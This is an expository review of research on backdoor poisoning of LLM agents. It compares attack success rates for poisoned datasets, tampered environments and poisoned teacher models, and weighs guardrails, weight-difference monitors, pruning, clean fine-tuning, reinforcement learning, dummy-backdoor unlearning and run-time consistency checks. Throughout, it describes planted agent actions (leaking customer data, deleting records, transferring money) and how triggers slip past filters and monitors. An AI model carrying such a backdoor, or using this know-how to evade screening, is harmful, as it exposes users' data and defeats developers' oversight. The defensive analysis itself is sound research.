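The attack's success also depends on the victim's model, so a weak model can make a dataset look safer than it is. With 200 poisoned conversations, the attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. When agents that had learned the backdoor from shop conversations were tested on airline customer service, the 7-billion model still leaked data in 82% of runs, but the 3-billion model did so in only 1%.

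The poisoned agents scored slightly lower than clean ones on ordinary tasks, although Boisvert and colleagues write that they matched. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of shop tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean data, and between 35.4% and 39.1% after fine-tuning on poisoned data. All six poisoned agents, three at each of the two smaller model sizes, scored below the same model fine-tuned on clean data. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but the consistent direction suggests that poisoning does reduce performance slightly. A developer who has only the supplier's dataset can't make this comparison and sees only that fine-tuning made the agent much better at its job.

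Task performance drops more when the planted action interferes with the task. When the team trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack success rate was 69% and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

### Meaningful and random triggers

The team also compared the accessibility passage with a string of the same length made of random-looking identifiers, such as request and session codes.

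| Trigger on websites | ASR, 5% poison | ASR, 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Meaningful, 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
| Random, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

Boisvert and colleagues argue that random text lacks the patterns of ordinary language, so a model needs many more examples to connect it with an action. Adding poisoned examples also hurt the agent's performance. With the short random trigger, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 25% cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 21.6% to 11.4%. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in pretraining with a file path and a rare string as triggers.

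The triggers that a filter for strange text could catch need more poisoned trajectories than the ones it would miss, which is a problem for screening.

### Records from a tampered environment

Developers who don't trust any supplier can collect trajectories with their own agent. They usually have a strong teacher model work in a real or simulated environment, then fine-tune a smaller student model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only a page or a tool in that environment can still poison the student.

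The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them, so the recording shows an agent reading that text and taking the attacker's action. In the shop, the instructions came from a tool described as logging compliance checks, and 200 of the 4,000 recorded samples were poisoned. On the websites, they were in hidden text on some pages, and 1,242 of 54,000 steps were poisoned. The website recordings also had to pass two quality checks. One language model described the goal each stretch of browsing seemed to serve, and another kept only the stretches that made sense for their goals.

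| Student agent | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tools (7 billion parameters) | 17% | 100% | 22.6%, 43.8% |
| Websites (8 billion parameters) | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6%, 16.3% |

The first column shows that the attack is more than prompt injection. The hidden instructions already worked on the student some of the time before it was trained on the teacher's recordings, but after that training it followed them almost always. Deleting the malicious page would not undo this change, and the attacker could exploit it by showing the student the same text somewhere else.

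The increase may not all come from the poison. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so it may have been too incompetent to follow an attacker's instructions either. A student trained on recordings from an untampered environment would have been a better control. The test also used the full injected text as the trigger, so it does not show whether a harmless-looking phrase from the same page would have been enough. The result is best read as evidence that the student learned to obey one particular injection, which is narrower than the backdoors from a poisoned dataset.

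### What four guardrail models caught

Boisvert and colleagues then tried to find the poison with guardrails, which are separate models that label text or actions as safe or unsafe. They tested IBM's Granite Guardian, ServiceNow's AprielGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples the guardrail detected, followed by its false-positive rate (FPR).

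| Guardrail model | Supplied data, shop | Supplied data, websites | Tampered environment, shop | Tampered environment, websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

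In ten of the sixteen cases, the guardrail flagged harmless samples at least as often as poisoned ones, so its flags did not help identify the poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless shop conversations because customers gave their addresses and card numbers, which is normal in a shop.

The guardrails failed mainly because they judge each piece of text in isolation. A privacy notice is harmless, and a tool call containing a customer's address is routine in customer service. A reviewer can spot the leak only by comparing the call with the customer's request and seeing that nothing in the request required it. *PASTABench* (2026) finds the same weakness in agent guardrails more generally, which typically assess decisions one at a time and so struggle to detect harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps. Guardrails did little better on live agents. In the tests reported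 in *ASEval* (2026), Qwen3Guard caught between 3.3% and 17.8% of harmful runs.

Some newer guardrails read a whole run. *AgentDrift* (2026) describes one, AgentDoG, which was trained on synthetic trajectories and labels a run unsafe only if unsafe behavior occurs. That rule is sensible for screening training data, because a run in which the teacher ignores an injection is a good example for the student. Boisvert and colleagues did not test a guardrail of this kind. One might catch a leak of customer data, but it would have nothing to flag in Yang and colleagues' translation trajectories, where every step was ordinary.

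As a second reason for the results on the tampered environments, Boisvert and colleagues say that the injected instructions disabled Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard as well as fooling the teacher. Both had lower detection rates there than on the supplied data. But they had caught at most 1% of the poison in the supplied data, so the rates could have fallen by at most one percentage point.

### The poison that remains

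A filter that catches some of the poison may still leave enough to plant the backdoor. If a dataset has $m$ poisoned samples and the attack fails with fewer than $k$, a filter has to detect at least a share

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{m}$$

of them. For the shop's tampered environment, $m$ is 200. Taking 80 as the number that does almost nothing, the filter needs to catch 60%. The best guardrail caught 20.8%, which leaves $200 \times 0.792 \approx 158$ poisoned samples, well above the 100 that gave a 97% ASR in the supplied data.

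That figure depends on how the team counted detections. In the shop test, a detection counted only if the guardrail flagged the exact turn that contained the injected text, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard usually flagged a customer's personal details instead. A developer can't tell correct flags from incorrect ones and would probably discard every flagged conversation. If the guardrail flagged poisoned conversations for personal details about as often as harmless ones, around 100 poisoned conversations would remain, which is close to the threshold, and the developer would have discarded half of the harmless ones.

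For the websites, Boisvert and colleagues report that AprielGuard would leave 372 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. The 69.3% detection rate in their table gives $1{,}242 \times 0.307 \approx 381$. The small difference is consistent with rounding the rate to 70% and doesn't change their argument, but the argument is weaker than they suggest. They compare the remainder with 225, the smallest number of samples that had any effect, but the nearly certain attack took 454, and the effect of 381 is unknown. The thresholds also come from the supplied data, which had a different trigger. Instructions that already fool an untrained student 41% of the time may need fewer samples to take hold.

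AprielGuard's result on the tampered websites also looks much better if the developer treats a flag as a warning about the whole dataset. The guardrail missed 31% of the poisoned samples, so it would be a poor way to clean the dataset. But it flagged about 861 of them, and its false-positive rate on harmless samples rounded to 0.0%. A developer who opened a few flagged samples would find the same block of instructions in each, and could then search the whole dataset for it. An attacker could make that search harder by wording the instructions differently on each page, but the flags could still alert the developer to a problem with the dataset.

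Even a filter that caught 99.5% of Hu and colleagues' half a million poisoned pretraining documents would leave 2,500, and their agent still responded to the trigger occasionally when trained on that few. The documents were ordinary prose, so the filter would also have no odd wording to match.

### Reading the records before use

Yang and colleagues advise checking the quality and toxicity of agent data before training on it. Boisvert and colleagues' experiments also test this advice, but only for checks done by software. The guardrails checked for toxicity. As for quality, the shop conversations came from successful runs, and two models had judged that the tampered web recordings made sense, so the poisoned data showed the same signs of quality as the rest.

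A person reading the same data would do better, because the leaks are not subtle to someone who looks at the actions. If 2.5% of the conversations are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 120 includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{120} \approx 95\%$$

At five minutes each, that is ten hours of work. On the websites, with 1% of the steps poisoned, the developer would need to read about 300 steps. A guardrail can make the reading more efficient even if it is a poor filter. In the supplied web data with 454 poisoned samples, AprielGuard would flag about 290 steps, and about 14 of those would be poisoned. If the developer picked 290 steps at random, about three would be poisoned.

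Poisoning by insertion can also leave visible inconsistencies. In the poisoned shop conversation that Boisvert and colleagues print in shortened form, a tool looks up one customer but returns another's record, and the agent then leaks the first customer's details. A consistency check on names would have caught the mismatch, but a more careful attacker would avoid it.

Developers can also count the actions recorded in the training data, as they can count a finished agent's calls. If a hundred conversations send customer data to the same unfamiliar address, that address stands out in a list of destinations, however innocent the trigger is. An attacker could avoid this by using an address or tool that looks as if it belongs there, like the compliance log in the tampered shop. Someone would then have to check whether the shop really has such a log.

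Agents that reason at length before acting may be harder to poison without detection. In Syros and colleagues' poisoned runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had noticed the trigger and would act on it. When the team left these remarks out, the ASR on unfamiliar software projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger. A supplier would therefore have to choose between a weak backdoor and records that reveal it. This trade-off may be weaker for larger models, because the larger model still had an ASR of 61% on familiar tasks without the remarks.

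### A poisoned teacher and clean-looking text

Reading the data does not help if the poison is in the teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers during training, and the teacher supplies, at each word, the probabilities it would have given to every possible next word. The student adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

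Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the student's answer, $y_{<k}$ is the part of $y$ before position $k$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $\pi_\phi$ is the teacher. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ.

In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Alibaba, gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests containing a particular uncommon word. They tested chat models, not agents. When 0.5% of the training requests contained the word, the student models' attack success rate (ASR) was between 32% and 72%, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, it reached 89% in one pair. The students' training data contained no poisoned answers, and the backdoor still passed to them when the team deleted every harmful answer a student wrote during training.

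A screener would see harmless answers and a few requests containing an uncommon word. The backdoor is in the teacher's probabilities, which differ slightly when the word is present. When Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the same request with and without the word, the difference in the students' behavior almost disappeared. A developer would have to know the word to do the same.

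The students also gave harmful answers without the trigger more often than their teachers did. In the pair with the 89% ASR, the student did so for 16% of the matching requests, compared with at most 10% for the teachers. A developer who tested the finished student on ordinary harmful requests could notice that it refused fewer of them than before, but wouldn't learn from this which word had caused the change.

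## Retraining or unlearning a suspect agent

Screening can miss poisoned records, and a developer who downloads a finished model may have no records to screen. Either developer can still inspect the model's weights, delete some of them or train the model further. The least demanding option takes minutes, and the most demanding takes two more rounds of fine-tuning.

### Deleting small weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. It needs no data, and it could work against a backdoor stored in weights that the agent hardly uses for normal tasks. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* tests pruning on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, that the researchers had trained to misbehave when a request contained an ordinary piece of text. For example, a model would delete database rows when the user asked for an update. After the researchers removed 20% of each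 model's parameters, choosing ones near zero, the attack success rate was 69% to 77% on operating-system tasks, 95% to 97% on database tasks and 88% to 99% on shopping tasks.

The researchers think the neurons behind the backdoor are hard to remove without harming the agent, but the choice of weights to delete may matter more. A weight near zero contributes little to anything the model does, so deleting it probably affects the backdoor as little as the agent's other skills.

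### Comparing the model with its base

A developer who has both the suspect agent and the base model it came from can subtract one set of weights from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split this difference into separate directions of change. For each weight matrix,

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the size of a change and $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its direction. They found that the few largest changes correspond to behaviors the model acquired in fine-tuning. While the model works, a monitor can measure how closely its activations $a$, the lists of numbers that its layers compute, line up with one of these directions:

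$$\cos(a, u_i) = \frac{a \cdot u_i}{\|a\|\,\|u_i\|}$$

The developer records the normal range of this number on trusted text, then flags any task whose number falls outside that range. The method needs no examples of the poison.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the monitor on their backdoored agents. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of the harmless WebArena tasks. A flag on WebArena therefore did not help tell attacks from harmless tasks. If one in 100 τ-Bench tasks contained the trigger, the monitor would raise about 97 flags per 100 tasks, and only one would be correct.

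Boisvert and colleagues blame the trusted text used to set the normal range. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 samples from a mixture of general tool-use examples and airline conversations, and at most 7% of that mixture was about airlines. The test tasks were all about airlines, so ordinary requests looked abnormal. This explanation fits WebArena less well, because the 10,000 recordings used to set its range came from the same simulated websites.

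Part of the problem may be the number of comparisons, though nobody has tested this explanation. Suppose a monitor tracks 600 directions across a model's layers, and each one leaves its normal range on 0.5% of harmless tasks, independently of the others. The monitor would then flag $1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 95\%$ of harmless tasks. Agent runs are also long, so each direction has many chances to leave its normal range.

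The directions may be more useful for auditing a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at which inputs line up with them most strongly, and worked out that the makers of some commercial models had concentrated on mathematics, emoji or prompts for an image generator. A developer could look for a trigger the same way, though Boisvert and colleagues tested only the monitor. Neither monitoring nor auditing works if the attacker planted the backdoor in the base model, because the subtraction cancels it out.

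### Further training on clean data

Developers usually first try to repair a suspect model with clean fine-tuning, which means training it on trusted data in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own backdoored agents in 2024, using data from the same tasks. Their attack had changed only certain layers of each model, so they tested the repair with and without knowledge of which layers the attacker had trained. They averaged the results over three models.

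| Task | Defender knows the attacked layers | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Operating system | No | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Web shopping | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Web shopping | No | 95.4% | 94.4% |

No model's rate rose or fell by more than 5.6 points. If the test sets had about 20 and 36 cases, as the scores suggest, the largest change was one or two cases.

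Wang and colleagues called the attacks "extremely robust" to fine-tuning on trustworthy data. But they fine-tuned on only 30% of each task's data, probably about 60 operating-system trajectories and 105 shopping trajectories, and a developer could easily use more.

Later tests with more data gave similar results. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* reports training a backdoored database agent on general chat conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98% after one pass through the data and 95% after three. With 3,000, it was 97% and 93%. More training weakened the backdoor only slightly, though the conversations had little to do with databases.

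Boisvert and colleagues used data much closer to the agent's job. They first poisoned the models heavily, at a rate of 50% for the τ-Bench agent and 25% for the web agent. They then retrained the τ-Bench agent on 70 clean airline conversations plus 930 to 4,930 general tool-use examples. They retrained the web agent on the same collection of recordings that had carried the poison, with every poisoned sample removed. Few developers could get better clean data. The share of tasks completed initially rose, so the agents were learning from the new data, but the ASR stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena.

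### Why clean data leaves the backdoor in place

Suppose a share $p$ of the training samples contains the trigger. The training error is then

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{without}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{with}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{without}}$ is the average error on samples without the trigger and $L_{\text{with}}$ is the average error on samples that contain it. The attacker's behavior raises only $L_{\text{with}}$. In clean data for a rare trigger, $p = 0$ and the second term disappears, so training has no direct reason to change what the model does when it sees the trigger. The first term gives little indirect pressure either. A well-hidden backdoor leaves the agent's ordinary behavior intact, so $L_{\text{without}}$ is already low and the weights move only a little.

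Clean fine-tuning can still lower the attack success rate somewhat, because the same weights process both clean and triggered inputs, and any change to them can disturb the backdoor. This may be why it partly weakened the backdoor in Cheng and colleagues' phone agents.

For a common trigger, such as a request for sneakers, $p$ can be above zero, because trusted shopping records may include honest purchases that contradict the backdoor. Clean data should therefore cover as many subjects as possible, although this does not help when the trigger is a rare string or a planted notice.

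### Rewarding completed tasks

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes its better attempts more likely. Boisvert and colleagues tried this on a τ-Bench agent that had learned its backdoor from a dataset with 5% poison. They trained it on 200 shop tasks without the trigger, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. After three passes, the agent's completion rate on the test tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate (ASR) had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

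The trigger never appeared in this training, so the term $L_{\text{with}}$ was again missing. Adding it might not have helped. The method, group relative policy optimization, has the agent try each task several times and scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If an agent leaks data in 99.7% of triggered runs, a group of triggered attempts would rarely include one without a leak for training to favor. If it did, that attempt and a leaking one would both earn 1 for completing the task.

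Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps, which could penalize the leak itself, but they did not test this. Rewarding results could work against attacks that make the agent fail its task. Their agent that went to the attacker's website completed only 5% of its tasks, so it would lose reward if the training tasks contained the trigger.

### Installing a known backdoor, then unlearning it

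When the defender doesn't know the trigger, the most elaborate option is to add a second backdoor whose trigger they do know. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied this method on agents that use tools.

The defender plants a backdoor, B, in the suspect agent and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor, A. To plant B, the defender writes trajectories in which B's trigger leads to B's action, mixes them with the same number of ordinary trajectories, and fine-tunes the agent on the mixture. To remove B, the defender fine-tunes the agent again on trajectories in which B's trigger is present but the agent does the user's task. The defender can measure B at every stage because its trigger is known, but can't measure A.

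Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. A trigger could be the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. The planted actions included deleting a folder, changing a password and transferring money, after which the agent returned to the user's task. In each poisoned trajectory, the agent also wrote a fixed phrase when it noticed the trigger, so the team could measure whether it recognized a trigger separately from whether it took the harmful action. A and B always had different triggers and different actions.

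They tried 115 pairs, and B failed to install in 15 of them. The table shows what happened to A in the other 100 after B was installed and before anyone unlearned it.

| Outcome for A | What the team measured | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | A's action in under 5% of runs, with or without the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | A's action in at most 5% of triggered runs, but the agent still recognized the trigger in at least half | 19 |
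| Persistent | A's action in at least half of triggered runs | 15 |
| Partly preserved | Anything in between | 10 |

Huang and colleagues report 56% for "115 experiments", but that figure is the share of these 100 pairs. The 15 failures matter less in practice, since a developer would notice them by testing B's trigger and could try another. With 100 pairs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 66%, so installing B on its own is little better than a coin toss as a defense.

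Unlearning B was much more effective than the first step. Huang and colleagues report that it erased almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In 22 of the 40 runs they list in detail, the unlearning trajectories only completed the user's task, and A's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of these. In the other 18, the trajectories also taught the agent to announce B's trigger and decline to act on it, and A's ASR ended below 5% in 14. The listed runs lean towards cases in which A had not survived the first step, so 35 successes out of 40 probably overstates how well unlearning works on a backdoor that does survive it.

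### When one trigger sets off the other action

In 8 of the 19 rerouted pairs, A's trigger set off B's action in at least half of the triggered runs. This was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities (6 of 10 pairs, against 2 of 9 for different types). No backdoor persisted when A and B shared a trigger type.

Huang and colleagues think the model had learned one link between the phrase and the action, and training on B overwrote it. In their data, every trigger of one type had the same phrase, so the result may come from how they built the experiment. A real attacker would write a different phrase or none at all, and a defender who guessed the right type of trigger might gain less.

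Rerouting would be harmless if B's action were harmless. Huang and colleagues describe the defensive backdoor as having a benign response, but in their experiments they drew B's action from the same list of attacks as A's. Whether a harmless B would displace A as often is an open question. It matters because no sensible developer would protect an agent by training it to take a harmful action, such as transferring money.

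### How this bears on the 2024 claim

Wang and colleagues' finding of extreme robustness still holds for the treatment they tested, but it is too strong as a claim about retraining in general. In Huang and colleagues' tests, unlearning a second backdoor removed most of the original ones without the defender seeing the original triggers. Wang and colleagues left open whether effective defenses exist and suggested working on the model's parameters, for example by distillation. In Fu and colleagues' later tests, however, the student models picked up the teacher's backdoor.

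The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues used a different model, tasks and triggers. Nobody has run their two steps on the 2024 agents. Their study also did not give the same backdoored agents an equal amount of ordinary clean fine-tuning as a control. Half of B's training data was ordinary trajectories, so without that control it is hard to know how much of the 56% came from the second backdoor and how much from further training of any kind.

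Unlearning backdoor B probably affects backdoor A because both use some of the same internal mechanisms. Huang and colleagues compared eight pairs of backdoors. Of the 1,000 weights that changed most when A was installed, at most 0.4% were also among the 1,000 that changed most for B. The 1,000 neurons most affected by each backdoor overlapped by 23% to 79%. The overlap was about as large in pairs where A persisted as in pairs where B erased it, so it does not predict whether unlearning B will remove A.

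### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors at once in case some are removed. Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four backdoors into one model and then installed an unrelated backdoor, B. Installing B erased an original backdoor in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% for backdoors planted alone. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly preserved. Unlearning B then brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

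The team also tested a defender who knows one of the original triggers, perhaps because a user reported an incident. Unlearning that backdoor also brought the success rate of 52 of 60 others in the same models below 5%. The network-address trigger was the least useful to unlearn, and in one model a backdoor that sent money whenever the request was in French still worked every time afterwards. A developer who finds and removes one backdoor has good reason to expect that others are gone too, but should keep checking the agent's actions.

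Attackers have other ways to make a backdoor last. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had best survived the first step on the everyday tasks and planted them again, using trajectories from a different teacher model. Both the old and new versions worked in 100% of triggered runs at first. After the defender's B, four of the five new versions were gone, whereas the old ones had kept an ASR of 54% to 77%. Huang and colleagues conclude that durability depends on the form of the teacher's trajectories. Some of the drop was likely anyway, because they had picked the five strongest survivors and repeats of extreme results are usually less extreme. They also point to a 2026 method that designs poison to survive later fine-tuning, which they did not test.

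### Traces left inside the model, and damage to its skills

A model with a low ASR may still retain traces of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that each layer makes more likely in the model's output. In their example, a backdoor triggered by a network address made the agent transfer money. After they installed and unlearned a different backdoor, the agent behaved normally on that address, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the ten strongest candidates at some middle layers.

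This is one example, and its meaning is uncertain. Before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent when the address was harmless, so finding them afterward does not prove that the agent still recognizes the trigger. A little more training could bring the behavior back, but Huang and colleagues did not test that.

Repeated fine-tuning can also damage the agent. The original Qwen3-8B completed 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the task group, and the repaired agents stayed in roughly that range. But the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The team tried several rates on seven of the backdoors. For two of them, the rate used throughout the study cut task completion to 4% or less, while higher and lower rates left it at 38% to 77%. Testing the backdoors did not reveal this damage, so a developer has to test ordinary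 tasks after every round.

### Related methods tested on models that are not agents

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure on chat models, with the kind of control that Huang and colleagues' study lacks. The attacker's backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The defender used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then fine-tuned the model on 200 more examples that paired the known trigger with refusals.

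The method depends on different backdoors having similar effects inside the model. For each trigger, the team averaged the change in a layer's activations when they added the trigger to a request. They then compared these averages between triggers using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

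The table gives the ASR for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three different hidden triggers, each tested on 99 harmful requests.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
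| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

CROW trains a model to keep its internal states consistent from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for an internal disturbance that produces harmful answers and trains the model to resist it. BEEAR came closest to the dummy backdoor, but on the random string it cut the model's score for helpful answers from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

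The second row is the control. Fine-tuning on refusals without a known trigger left far more of the backdoor in place than planting and removing a dummy backdoor did, so the dummy seems to have an effect beyond that of extra training. The dummy method also worked on two other model families, where the final ASR was at most 3%.

The defense barely worked when the dummy backdoor and the attacker's backdoor had different goals. A dummy that made the model begin its replies with an insult had almost no effect on a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the defender has to know roughly what the attacker wants.

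This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, in which A and B always had different actions. But all of their backdoors had the agent notice a trigger, write a phrase about it, do an unrelated task with its tools and then return to the user's request, so the model may have learned them as variations on one goal. Yang and colleagues' translation agent, which only prefers one legitimate tool to another, shares little of that pattern, so there is no good reason yet to expect the method to remove that preference. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test attackers who design a backdoor to work differently from the likely dummy.

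Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, kept the known backdoor instead of removing it. Their method is for a developer who has to train on a suspect dataset. The developer adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the samples and gives those samples new labels. In a task with $n$ labels, the new label is

$$h(i) = i + n$$

so "positive" and "negative" each get a second label with the same meaning. When the model is in use, the developer adds the harmless trigger to every input and accepts only the new labels. The attacker's trigger points to one of the old labels, which no longer counts. For tasks that produce text, a fixed prefix on the answer takes the place of the new label.

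The attackers had poisoned 2% of the training data, or 5% for one type of attack. On news classification, the attack success rate fell from between 92% and 99% to at most 2%. On mathematics problems, it fell from between 85% and 94% to under 1%. On customer reviews, it was still 3% to 20%. The models misjudged about 8% of clean reviews, so some of that is ordinary error. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about four points of the undefended models in these tests.

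Zhao and colleagues tested only tasks with a single input and a single answer. An agent has no fixed set of labels to duplicate, and it keeps reading new text throughout a run. Someone would have to test whether a harmless trigger in the request still has any effect several steps later, when the attacker's trigger arrives on a web page.

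## Checking an agent's thoughts and actions as it runs

If retraining may have left a backdoor in place, a developer can still use a run-time check, which monitors the agent's thoughts, actions or both during a task and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because it looks for the behavior. The check can also catch backdoors triggered by conditions that arise in real use but that testers didn't think of. However, planted actions are hard to tell from the many odd but harmless things that agents do.

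### Detectors designed for text classifiers

Yang and colleagues tried DAN, a detector that four of them had published in 2022 for models that sort text into categories. DAN compares the model's activations $x$ on a piece of text with its activations on clean text:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for clean text, and $\Sigma$ describes how much clean text varies in each direction. A small departure from $\mu$ in a direction where clean text hardly varies therefore gives a high score.

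A classifier gives one answer, but an agent writes a thought at every step, and the defender can't know which one the attacker has altered. The team tested DAN in two settings. In the first, they computed the score over all the thoughts. In the second, which they admit is impractical, they told the defender when the trigger appeared, so that only the next thought mattered. They summarized each thought either by its last token or by the average of all its tokens.

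The table gives results against the sneaker attacks for 50 poisoned trajectories, with a range for the two summaries. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The last column is the share of poisoned samples that DAN accepted as clean when its threshold was set to flag 5% of clean samples.

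| Attack | Defender knows when the trigger appeared | AUROC | Poisoned samples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | No | 74% | 95–96% |
| Query-Attack | Yes | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| Observation-Attack | No | 62–65% | 100% |
| Observation-Attack | Yes | 68–69% | 100% |

A detector that flagged 5% of samples at random would accept 95% of the poisoned ones. DAN did no better than that against the Query-Attack in the realistic setting, and did worse against the Observation-Attack. Its AUROC was above 50% because poisoned thoughts were somewhat stranger than the typical clean thought. But the threshold was set to flag only the strangest 5% of clean thoughts, and the poisoned thoughts were less strange than those.

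Yang and colleagues say these attacks are hard to detect because the agent's thoughts are long. The attacker may add only one brand name to a long, otherwise ordinary passage about sizes and prices. The researchers expect a Thought-Attack to be even harder to detect, but did not test DAN on one.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* compares three other borrowed methods. ONION, from 2020, looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. It scores word $i$ by

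$$s_i = p - p_{-i}$$

where $p$ is the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds it, and $p_{-i}$ is the perplexity without that word. ONION is the tool that ranked everyday triggers about twenty places down. A filter would have to delete about twenty other words before it reached the trigger, and few requests would survive that.

In the second method, the agent rewrites the user's request before acting on it, which might remove a trigger that depends on exact wording. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 80% to 99% in most tests, and 46% to 58% for one attack on operating-system tasks. If the trigger is what the user is asking for, such as sneakers, the rewritten request still has to mention it or something close to it. Rewriting also can't remove a trigger that arrives later on a web page.

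SelfCheckGPT was designed to catch made-up facts by having a model answer several times and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign of guessing. Used on backdoored agents, it left the attack success rate at 52% to 94% and flagged 7% to 32% of harmless runs. It probably misses attacks because a reliable backdoor does the same thing every time, and flags harmless runs because ordinary agents often solve a task in several ways.

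### Two consistency checks

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* presents ReAgent, a defense that a team at Stony Brook University and Penn State built specifically for agents in 2025. It relies on the idea that a planted action will usually be inconsistent with either the thought that precedes it or the request that started the task.

Let $t_i$ and $a_i$ be the thought and the action at step $i$, which earlier formulas combined as $ta_i$. The checks work as follows.

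1. At each step, a language model judges whether the action $a_i$ is consistent with the thought $t_i$.
2. When the task is finished, the model reads the thoughts and reconstructs the request that would explain them, $q' = M(t_1, \dots, t_N)$.
3. The model judges whether $q'$ is consistent with the user's real request $q$.
4. ReAgent raises an alarm if any of these judgments is negative.

Suppose a user asks an agent to raise some employees' salaries in a database, and the agent raises them and then deletes those employees' records. If its thought mentions only the raise, the action doesn't match and the first check should catch it. If the thought mentions the deletion too, the thought and action agree, but the reconstructed request includes a deletion that the user never asked for. The team argues that the attacker therefore can't evade both checks.

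The judge is the agent's own model, given a few worked examples for each kind of task. The team also tried standard measures of text similarity instead, but these separated attacks from normal runs poorly because the real and reconstructed requests often differ by only a word or two. DAN had a similar problem with long thoughts.

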